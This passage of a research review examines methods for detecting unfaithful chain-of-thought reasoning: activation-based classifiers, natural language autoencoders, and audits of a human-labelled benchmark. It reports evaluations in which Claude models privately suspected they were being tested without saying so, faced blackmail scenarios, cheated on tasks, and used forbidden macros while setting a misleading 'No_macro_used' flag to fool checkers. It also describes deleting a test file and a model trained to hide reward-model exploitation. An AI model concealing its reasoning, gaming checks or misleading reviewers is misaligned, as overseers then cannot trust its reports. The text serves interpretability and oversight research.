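Since the anchors come from labelled texts, using the test texts to choose them would inflate the results. Wang and colleagues say they chose the anchors using separate discovery questions and fixed them before training the classifier. In each split, they also kept all texts about the same question together in either the training or the test data. This is the right procedure, but they don't report how many discovery questions they used or whether the dataset sizes they list include them.

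In the transfer results, anchors from a different dataset worked almost as well, even though they couldn't have been influenced by the target dataset's labels. If there was a leak through the anchors, it therefore probably had little effect on the FaithCoT-Bench results. The transfer results don't rule out the possibility that the choice of configuration favoured VERITAS.

### The activations of a reader

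For VERITAS, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3 or Llama a question together with a finished chain of thought and recorded the activations as the model read them. Other models wrote most of these chains of thought, although Wang and colleagues present VERITAS as putting the model's own computation into words. The chains of thought in FaithCoT-Bench come from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those in BonaFide come from ten different models.

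Any computation that GPT-4o-mini left out of its stated reasoning happened inside GPT-4o-mini, so Qwen3's activations can't contain information about it unless Qwen3 can infer it from the text. VERITAS is therefore closer to a text classifier that uses another model's activations than to a measurement of the process behind the answer. Such a classifier can still be useful for detecting gaps in an argument and, on BonaFide, whether the text acknowledges following a hint.

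VERITAS gained no visible advantage on FaithCoT-Bench from using a model that had written some of the texts. It did slightly better with Qwen3-4B, which wrote none of them, than with Llama, which wrote some. A direct test would be to score Llama's own texts separately, using the original prompts, so that the recorded activations match the ones that produced the words.

### A comparison that the classifier doesn't use

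Wang and colleagues do compare activations with text in one part of the paper. They count the words in each phase of the chain of thought, giving a list of frequencies $f_p$, and add up the J-lens directions of those words. They then measure how well the sum aligns with every word's direction:

$$z^{\text{vis}}_{\ell,p} = D_\ell\,\text{norm}\big(D_\ell^\top f_p\big), \qquad z^{\text{in}}_{\ell,p} = D_\ell\,\frac{\bar h_{\ell,p}}{\lVert \bar h_{\ell,p}\rVert}$$

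where $D_\ell = W_U J_\ell$ contains all the J-lens directions. The first list describes the visible text and the second the activations, in the same units. For Qwen3 on TruthfulQA, the paper plots both along the direction that separates faithful from unfaithful texts. The two curves follow more similar trends when the text is faithful, particularly near the end.

A discrepancy score needs this kind of comparison, but VERITAS computes Map, Profile and Dynamics from $\bar h_{\ell,p}$ alone. Its classifier never receives $z^{\text{vis}}$, so it can't check whether the activations and the words agree. Like a probe, it learns which activations tend to accompany the label "unfaithful". CIE-Scorer does compute a distance between two representations, although its "external" one consists of hidden states.

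Researchers could easily add a real comparison by computing the cosine similarity between $z^{\text{in}}$ and $z^{\text{vis}}$ in each layer and phase and checking, without any training, whether it is lower for unfaithful texts. In *REVEAL*, each model reads its own activations, and one component compares the J-lens words from those activations with the content of the recorded response. However, *REVEAL* uses this comparison to select events, not to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

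### Process or writing style

A J-lens direction represents a disposition to write a word, so anchors such as "check" and "assess" don't necessarily describe what the model was doing. If a text says "let me verify this", a model reading it will probably become more inclined to write "check" or "correct". Faithful texts could then score higher on Checking because they contain more sentences about checking. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this suspicion by showing that the lens mainly predicts concepts over a short horizon, so its readings should depend heavily on the kind of sentence the model is processing.

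Both texts in a pair answer the same question, but different models may have written them. If Gemini's texts are more often faithful than those of the smaller models, many pairs will contrast Gemini's style with a weaker model's, and the anchors will partly represent this difference. Keeping each question in only the training set or the test set doesn't help, because texts by the same models appear in both sets. Researchers could form each pair from two texts by the same model, or train on texts from three models and test on texts from the fourth.

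The comparison methods include no classifier trained on the words alone. A logistic regression on word counts and text length, using the same labels and splits, would show how much of VERITAS's success requires activations. Researchers could also use the visible-text lists $z^{\text{vis}}$ for a finer control, by removing the part of each activation that can be predicted from the words of that phase and repeating the analysis on the rest.

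The J-lens is valuable in Claude because of evidence from interventions, and intervening on the anchors could provide the same kind of evidence. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes that lenses decode what hidden states contain but don't establish causes by themselves. Gurnee and colleagues swapped words and watched the answer change, but Wang and colleagues leave steering to future work. It is also unclear whether Gurnee and colleagues' results carry over to small models, because they studied mainly large ones and leave open whether small ones organise their activations in the same way. A first test would be to delete the Checking directions while Qwen3 writes its own reasoning. If the model still wrote "let me verify" but stopped catching its mistakes, the anchors would be involved in the checking itself, not only in the wording.

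## Translating activations into sentences

If the J-lens shows "test" and "fake", the words might describe the model's situation or the topic of a document it is reading. A full sentence could make clear which they describe, and researchers could compare it directly with the written reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude to write such sentences.

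### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. Its input is a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector, and the activation is inserted in place of one token's embedding. It then writes four or five short snippets. The second, the reconstructor, must reproduce the original activation from those snippets alone.

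Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\ \lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser $AV$ writes about it, and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it samples, so the researchers train it by reinforcement learning instead. In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

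The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Untrained copies don't work, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained both parts on pairs of these summaries and the matching activations. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this initial style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify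 Without Explaining* (2026) describes it as a measure of how far the verbaliser's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start.

The verbaliser therefore learns how to describe thoughts from guesses that another model made using only the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this introduces unknown biases.

### Suspicion of being tested

The researchers used NLAs to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally treated a situation as a test but did not say so in writing. In one of Anthropic's simulations, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The simulation tests whether the model will blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so. Its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test, but its translated activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed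 to manipulate me".

To measure how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and translated the activation at each. An LLM grader judged every translation, and one positive verdict was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers also graded 186 translations by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. A separate grader looked for suspicion in what the model had written.

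Of seven alignment evaluations and nine capability tests, 10 had translations that showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote about its suspicion. Written suspicion exceeded 5% only in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, gives individual rates of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

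The low rate in real conversations is important because the 50-token rule gives each transcript 50 chances to be flagged by mistake. If the method wrongly found suspicion in one translation in 200, independently each time, it would flag 22% of transcripts with no suspicion in them. Its false alarm rate per translation on ordinary conversations must therefore be much lower than one in 200.

They could still be common on evaluations, where the grader's standard looks generous. The grader counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. A model could recognise a benchmark's format without believing that anyone is grading its answers, so the 26% may consist largely of recognised formats, while the translations in the blackmail scenario express a suspicion about the model's own situation.

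The rule also conflicts with the researchers' advice to trust a specific claim more when it recurs at several tokens. Requiring, say, three positive translations out of 50 would follow that advice and show how much of the gap depends on isolated sentences.

The blackmail scenario is also the only evaluation where written suspicion was more common than translated suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling. If a model expresses its suspicion in 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, 50 random tokens will include at least one of them only about 28% of the time. But they also found that the suspicion was missing from translations at tokens right next to where the model wrote it. Sampling can't explain that, so an NLA can evidently miss suspicion even while the model is writing it down.

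Subtracting one rate from the other doesn't give the amount of hidden suspicion, because one comes from 50 points in a response and the other from all of it, and neither grader catches everything. The researchers recommend using the translated rate only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### Later Claude models

System cards, the reports that developers publish about testing a new model, describe the same gap in later versions of Claude. In an example from Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a simulated user may be considering self-harm. The model's written reasoning treats the user as a person who may be in distress, but the translation of one activation describes the assistant as "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

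A summary of this card, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports signs of internal suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. By turn of the conversation, the breakdown was as follows:

| Suspicion of being tested | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None found | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| Written only | 0.8% |
| Internal and written | 0.3% |

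Internal-only suspicion was the most common clear case, but the last two rows suggest that the internal method often misses suspicion. The model wrote about being tested in 1.1% of turns, and the method clearly detected suspicion in only about a quarter of those turns (0.3% of all turns). If it misses unwritten suspicion as often, the true rate is well above 6.5%. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers it possible that its models notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

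In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of test awareness and says the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. The higher figure for Mythos 5.2 doesn't necessarily mean that more awareness goes unstated, because the score doesn't depend on whether the model writes about its suspicion. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the 5.2 models voiced such suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

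### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a sentence true

Unlike a probe, which produces a number, an NLA produces text written by a language model, and that text may itself be unfaithful. The translation therefore needs its own faithfulness test, which the training objective doesn't provide.

To see why, suppose that $\sigma$ swaps the words "calm" and "angry" wherever they occur in a text. Take a trained NLA, apply the swap to everything the verbaliser writes, and undo it before the reconstructor reads the text:

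$$AV'(h)=\sigma(AV(h)),\quad AR'(z)=AR(\sigma^{-1}(z)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad AR'(AV'(h)) = AR(AV(h))$$

Every reconstruction is as good as before, but a calm state is now described as "angry". The objective rewards text for carrying information about the activation, whatever the words mean. Only the warm start and the penalty for moving away from it keep the words tied to their usual meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by altering the translations before the activations were reconstructed from them. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its snippets or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against a code in the exact wording or order, though a code that consistently swaps meanings could survive translation into French.

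A rewrite that removed contradictory claims substantially reduced the FVE. The researchers don't consider this evidence of hidden codes, because the rewrite deleted information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some of the information that helped the reconstructor probably came from false sentences.

Many of the verbaliser's claims are false. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports accuracy of about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific details such as quotes or numbers. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. A wrong title from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor, because it points to roughly the right kind of activation.

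The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, which suggests that better reconstruction did not require truer sentences. Deleting a single true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to be used to check individual sentences.

Chalnev independently developed a similar system. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval result mostly confirmed that the system could convert activations to text and back, not that the descriptions were good.

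All these error rates concern claims that can be checked against the text the model was reading. A claim that a scenario "felt constructed" to the model can't be checked this way, and it could be the verbaliser's own inference, since the verbaliser is a copy of Opus 4.6. For example, if an activation contains only information about an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown, the verbaliser may add that this looks like a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this kind of inference the most worrying possibility. Training may not remove it, because adding a sentence that follows from the rest of the description barely worsens the reconstruction.

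### Checks on the translations

The most convincing checks use other evidence to confirm a prediction drawn from a translation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and translations of the model's activations had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. Across five such transcripts, the translations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers, and they later found such data.

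In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends with 91" were already active in the original problem and outweighed the tool's result. This is a real discrepancy between the model's process and its text, supported by two quite different methods.

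No such record exists for suspicion of being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it and checked whether the translations changed too. They rewrote 11 evaluations to look more realistic, and suspicion then appeared in the translations less often or equally often in every case, though several differences were within the noise. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. That rewrite also removed the exam format, so the translations would change even if the verbaliser were only recognising formats.

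They also steered the model with a vector for the concept of being tested. Adding the vector increased suspicion in the translations in all six evaluations they tried, which is unsurprising because the researchers had just put that concept into the activation the NLA reads. Subtracting it reduced suspicion in the translations. This is better evidence because the scenario still contained all its suspicious details, so a verbaliser that was only inferring a test from them should have kept mentioning one.

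Researchers can also edit a translation and feed the change back into the model. If $z$ is the original text and $z'$ the edited one, the steering direction is

$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, and about half the time the model produced the new rhyme. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, though it worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

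An edit that names the new output may simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. Because the edit never named an odd number, it probably affected something the model computes before the answer. The model's preference for even numbers was fragile, however, and couldn't be reproduced on Anthropic's public interface. As with steering along a probe's direction, this shows that the model responds to the edited concept, but it doesn't show that the original sentence was accurate.

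The last check used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic reports that automated auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of runs with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one. But the researchers made the NLA from the altered model, so its verbaliser already had the planted information in its weights and may have recalled it instead of reading it from the activations. Repeating the test with an NLA made from the ordinary Haiku would distinguish these possibilities. This looks feasible, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs carry over to lightly fine-tuned versions of a model with little loss of FVE.

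### Readers that answer questions

Researchers have also trained models to answer specific questions about an activation. They train activation oracles, for example, on questions whose answers they already know. A researcher could then ask an oracle whether the model under study is aware of being tested, instead of waiting for that information to appear in an NLA's description.

However, the reader can guess an answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into such oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it confidently produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. StateWitness, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* places in the same family, tests for deception by comparing how strongly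 the reader favours each of two opposite answers. This compares the claim with its negation, but the reader can still favour an answer because it is plausible.

Better tests would use facts that researchers know independently. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which trains an NLA for the open model Qwen3-8B, includes one that uses activations from English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The model may have inferred a writer's native language to help predict the next word, even if it wouldn't state it when asked. Researchers can check whether the translation identifies that language correctly. To show that the information came from the activations and not from the verbaliser's guesswork, they would still need to compare the translation with a guess based on a summary of the essay.

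### When an unspoken suspicion is a missing reason

Even if the translation of the blackmail transcript is correct and Opus 4.6 did represent the scenario as a test, its stated reasoning is unfaithful by omission only if that affected what it did. Similarly, if a shopper notices a security camera but pays only because stealing is wrong, they can leave the camera out of their explanation and still explain the decision faithfully.

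Deciding this takes an intervention on the suspicion and a measurement of behaviour. Imagine 100 runs in which the model declines to blackmail and never mentions a test. If blocking the suspicion leads to blackmail in 12 of them, and blocking an unrelated concept does so in 2, the suspicion was decisive in about 10. In the other 90 the stated ethical reasons may have been enough. (They may also have been one of two sufficient reasons, in which case removing the suspicion alone would change nothing even though it played a part.)

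The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes an experiment from the J-lens work in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced a similar blackmail scenario. The model never resorted to blackmail at first, but it did in some runs after researchers switched off its internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional". Its suspicion that the scenario was fake was therefore a reason for at least some of its good behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports an earlier experiment in which suppressing such representations also increased misbehaviour in some cases.

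Anthropic inhibited vectors related to test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and found that misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly cooperation with human misuse. The effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited. Inhibition also reduced the model's written suspicion of being tested, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unwritten suspicion. To isolate it, researchers would have to analyse only the scenarios in which the model normally doesn't mention a test.

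The influence of suspicion can also differ between models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single environment, and being told about a test isn't the same as noticing one. But they suggest that an unspoken suspicion of being tested could be an important reason missing from one model's explanation and almost irrelevant to another model's behaviour.

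The score in the Mythos 5.2 card is meant to take this into account. A transcript gets 6 or more only if the internal readings connect the suspicion to a concrete choice. But a judge model infers that connection from an investigator's findings, so it is an interpretation and not a measured effect. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

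Sometimes a model's behaviour makes it plausible that the translated content influenced its output. A user told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Translations of its activations at that point included "compliance marker... to signal to potential checkers", but its written text never mentioned checkers. Anthropic did not test whether the translated content had any causal effect. However, the variable does nothing in the script, and it is hard to see what purpose it could have other than to mislead whoever checks the script.

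In a second case, the model deleted a test file, and about 10% of the translations referred to grading. Features from a sparse autoencoder indicated rule-breaking but gave no evidence of thoughts about a grader. Anthropic trusted the translations and suggested that the autoencoder was too limited to have the right feature. That may be right, but if researchers explain away disagreement between the two tools, they can't count agreement as confirmation. Anthropic could have removed the reference to rewards from the system prompt, then checked whether the translations stopped mentioning grading and whether the model still deleted the file.

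## Testing the scores against human labels

Shen and colleagues trained and tested CIE-Scorer on labels from people who had read the chains of thought, and Wang and colleagues used the same collection for four of the five datasets in their tests of VERITAS. The accuracy of both detectors therefore measures agreement with these readers. The value of that agreement depends on how the readers chose their labels and what else those labels correlate with.

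### How the annotators decided

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions each from LogiQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA, and 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Two open models (Llama and Qwen) and two closed ones (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini) answered them with a chain of thought, which gave more than 1,000 usable texts. Two experts on language model reasoning then judged whether each text was faithful. They noted the reason and the steps at fault for each text they judged unfaithful.

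The annotators looked for eight signs, four for each class of unfaithfulness:

| Class | Sign in the text |
|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | Argues at length for the chosen option and neglects the others |
| | Dismisses the rejected options with little or no analysis |
| | Changes earlier conclusions to fit the final answer |
| | Expresses confidence without giving support for it |
| Spurious chain | Skips steps that the conclusion needs |
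| | Reverses a claim without explanation |
| | Gives weak or irrelevant reasons |
| | Consists mostly of incoherent or irrelevant steps |

Skipped steps account for 48% of the spurious chains, and one-sided argument for 42% of the post-hoc cases.

In the first round, the annotators worked independently and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed every text on which they disagreed or had low confidence, and finally checked each other's labels until they reached consensus. They discarded the texts on which they couldn't agree. Shen and colleagues report the final agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

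$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if they assigned their labels at random. If two annotators each call 30 of 100 texts unfaithful and agree on 90 texts, $p_e$ is $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$ and kappa is 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. The benchmark's kappa values range from 0.81 to 0.97 across its datasets.

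These values are high, but the annotators reached them after persuading each other and dropping the cases they couldn't resolve. First-round agreement would be more informative because it would show whether two people independently reach the same verdict about the same text.

### What a reader can know

The annotators were instructed to judge whether a text reflects the model's internal reasoning process, but they saw only the question, the text and the answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the process is unobservable and that they use visible signs as a substitute. They leave checking these signs against the model's internals to future work. Until that is done, a detector's agreement with the labels shows only that it can predict how readers judge a text.

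Some of the signs annotators look for have little to do with how the model reached its answer. If a model never considered options B to D, an explanation that argues only for A describes its reasoning accurately, but an annotator may mark it as one-sided. In one published example, a model was asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and has kept that meaning, concluded that it never stood for any phrase, and chose the matching option, which was right. The annotators called the explanation unfaithful because, they said, it overturned its earlier reasoning without explaining why. But the conclusion seems consistent with that reasoning, since a word borrowed from Greek isn't an abbreviation.

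Errors in the other direction are probably more common, because an unfaithful text can show none of the eight signs. For example, Claude's unfaithful explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one shows none of them.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) gives some idea of how well people infer a model's process from its text. The researchers deleted single sentences from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on school maths problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, the original had depended on the deleted sentence. Eighty graduates then saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one whose removal had changed it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular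 choice was right only about 40% of the time.

This task is harder than the annotators' task. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence it depended on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Deleting the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres had no effect, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the problem. A participant who chose that sentence had understood the argument and was wrong only about the effect of deleting it. Still, the annotators of FaithCoT-Bench had to make a similar inference from the steps of an argument to what the model did with them, and nobody has tested how well they do this.

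LLM judges make the same inference as the human annotators, from the same text. In the benchmark's comparison of eleven methods, a judge that assessed the whole chain of thought had the highest F1 in 13 of 16 model-dataset combinations. The benchmark's prompt for such judges repeats the annotators' definitions, so a judge may score well mainly because it applies the same rules for reading the text.

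### Wrong answers and unfaithful labels

The instruction sheet also told annotators to ignore whether the answer was right. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi examined how far the labels are independent of correctness in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, an audit of the benchmark. They used its public release of May 2026, which has 1,303 texts with complete labels:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
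|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Of the 340 unfaithful texts, 233 (69%) end in a wrong answer. Annotators called 45% of the texts with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers.

The effect on a detector's AUROC is easiest to see by counting pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful text, of which the table allows 340 × 963 = 327,420:

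| Unfaithful text | Faithful text | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Right answer | 48.5% |
| Right answer | Wrong answer | 9.2% |
| Wrong answer | Wrong answer | 20.0% |
| Right answer | Right answer | 22.3% |

A detector that recognised wrong answers and nothing else would get the 48.5% right and the 9.2% wrong. It would tie on the rest, and a tie counts as half. Its AUROC would be 0.485 + 0.423/2, or about 0.70, without any information about faithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues report 0.696 for this rule on the 633 texts for which they had all the measures they wanted to compare. (Nobody could use the rule in practice, because it requires the answer key.)

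Before splitting the texts this way, Angdembay and colleagues had to work out what the labels meant. The benchmark combines correctness and faithfulness in a four-way code, and its documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. They found the error by comparing the codes with the answers stored in the release. An entry on the project's public issue tracker reported the same mismatch on 9 July 2026, and the maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July. The labels themselves weren't affected, but anyone who had relied on the documentation would have treated right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right.

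The strength of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness also depends on the version of the dataset. The benchmark paper reports 204 unfaithful texts with wrong answers and 185 with right ones, so only 52% of the unfaithful texts had wrong answers. By the same count of pairs, a detector that only recognised wrong answers would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Between the two versions, the number of unfaithful texts with right answers fell from 185 to 107, although the total number of texts grew from 1,183 to 1,303. At least 78 texts must have lost that label or been removed, which is a lot of change for labels with such high reported agreement. The old labels are no longer public, so readers cannot check which texts changed.

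There are two plausible reasons for the link between correctness and faithfulness. Models may invent more of their reasoning when a question is too hard for them, which is how Shen and colleagues interpret the high rates on TruthfulQA and the biomedical questions. The annotators may also have been influenced by the answer. Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could probably see whether the answer was right, and a reader who knows that an answer is wrong will look harder for a fault and find one more often. *FaithCoT-Bench* presents the correlation (0.286 in the older version) as evidence that correctness and faithfulness are only weakly associated. The correlation is weak, but it is enough for a detector of wrong answers to get a respectable score for detecting unfaithful reasoning.

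*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses a different measure of unfaithfulness that doesn't rely on annotators, and reports no consistently clear association with correctness across datasets and models. This fits the idea that some of the link between unfaithfulness and error comes from the annotation, though the two measures may just capture different things.

### Right and wrong answers apart

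To see what detectors of unfaithfulness pick up besides error, Angdembay and colleagues scored them separately on right and wrong answers. Most of their measures need no second language model to pass judgement:

- **Step removal** deletes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes.
- **Prefix instability** measures how much the probabilities of the answer options shift from one step to the next.
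- **Unsupported steps** counts the steps that, according to a small model trained to recognise entailment, don't follow from the question and the earlier steps.

They also prompted GPT-4o-mini as a judge. It saw the question, the options and the full text, but not the correct answer.

| Measure | All texts | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
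| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| LLM judge, same texts | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| LLM judge, all 1,303 texts | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On wrong answers, none of the algorithmic measures does detectably better than chance, though the intervals are wide enough to allow a modest effect (up to about 0.6 for step removal). A classifier that the researchers trained on the words of the texts also failed on wrong answers. On right answers, several measures work moderately well, but counting unsupported steps does hardly better than counting all the steps. The share of unsupported steps performs at chance on both right and wrong answers, so the count mostly detects long texts.

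The judge is the only text-based method that beats the answer key, at 0.782 against 0.703 on the full set. It is partly detecting wrong answers, which its scores predict with an AUROC of 0.684. Within each half, the answers are either all correct or all wrong, so correctness can't help the judge. Its results there, 0.830 and 0.679, reflect something else that the annotators also noticed.

The judge's score dropped more on wrong answers to logic puzzles than on wrong answers to algebra problems. On algebra, it scored 0.905 on right answers and 0.880 on wrong ones. On logic puzzles, the score fell from 0.799 to 0.624. One reason may be that an algebraic step either follows or doesn't, whereas an honest misjudgement in a logic puzzle can look much like a made-up argument.

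### Why step removal points the wrong way

For a chain of thought $c$ with $T$ steps and a final answer $a$, the step-removal score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a\mid c) - P(a\mid c\setminus c_i)\big|$$

where $c \setminus c_i$ is the text without step $i$. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full text, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.75 after the removal of each of three steps, the score is (0 + 0.3 + 0.15)/3 = 0.15. As in Lanham's test of cutting the reasoning short, a large change is supposed to indicate a faithful text.

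An AUROC of 0.349 means that unfaithful texts tend to score higher than faithful ones. Among texts with right answers, the faithful ones average 0.230 and the unfaithful ones 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the answer depends on the text. A model that has really solved a problem can work out a deleted step from the question, so it can still reach its answer. A rationalisation supports an answer that the model can't reach independently, so the answer loses support when a step is deleted.

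This makes sense if the original cause of the answer is no longer in the prompt. It is less convincing for ordinary questions, where a model that settled on its answer before writing should be able to keep it even if the text changes. A simpler explanation is that the score measures the model's uncertainty. Texts with wrong answers average 0.371 if faithful and 0.397 if unfaithful, close to the average for unfaithful texts with right answers. Only faithful texts with right answers stand out. These probably include most of the questions the model found easy, and deleting a sentence has little effect on an answer the model is sure of. Uncertainty affects at least one other measure of this kind. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, unfaithfulness at the answer step rises with the entropy of the final answer in every dataset and model, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. Comparing only texts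 with the same $P(a \mid c)$ would show whether the tightness of the connection explains any of the remaining difference in scores.

The disagreement between step removal and the annotators doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Angdembay and colleagues therefore also tested the score on texts they had labelled by intervention. The unfaithful texts came from problems the model had first answered wrongly, then answered correctly when a hint named the answer, without mentioning the hint. The score again tended to be higher for the unfaithful texts, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. No annotator was involved, and both kinds of text end in right answers. But the faithful texts all came from problems the model had solved without help, where both explanations predict low scores. The researchers present the result as confirming their mechanism, not as independent evidence against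 the measure.

Using step removal as ground truth for other detectors would be unwise, whichever explanation is right. One signal in the audit had a correlation of 0.87 with the step-removal score but predicted the human labels no better than chance.

### Probes on the same labels

Angdembay and colleagues also tested internal signals in the audit. They fed each text back to the model that had written it, Llama or Qwen, and recorded the activations at the last token in every layer. They then trained linear probes to distinguish faithful from unfaithful texts, again separately for right and wrong answers.

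Picking the best of some thirty layers inflates the result, since one of them will do well by luck. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels, trained the probes again and took the best layer of the shuffled run too. After $B$ shuffles,

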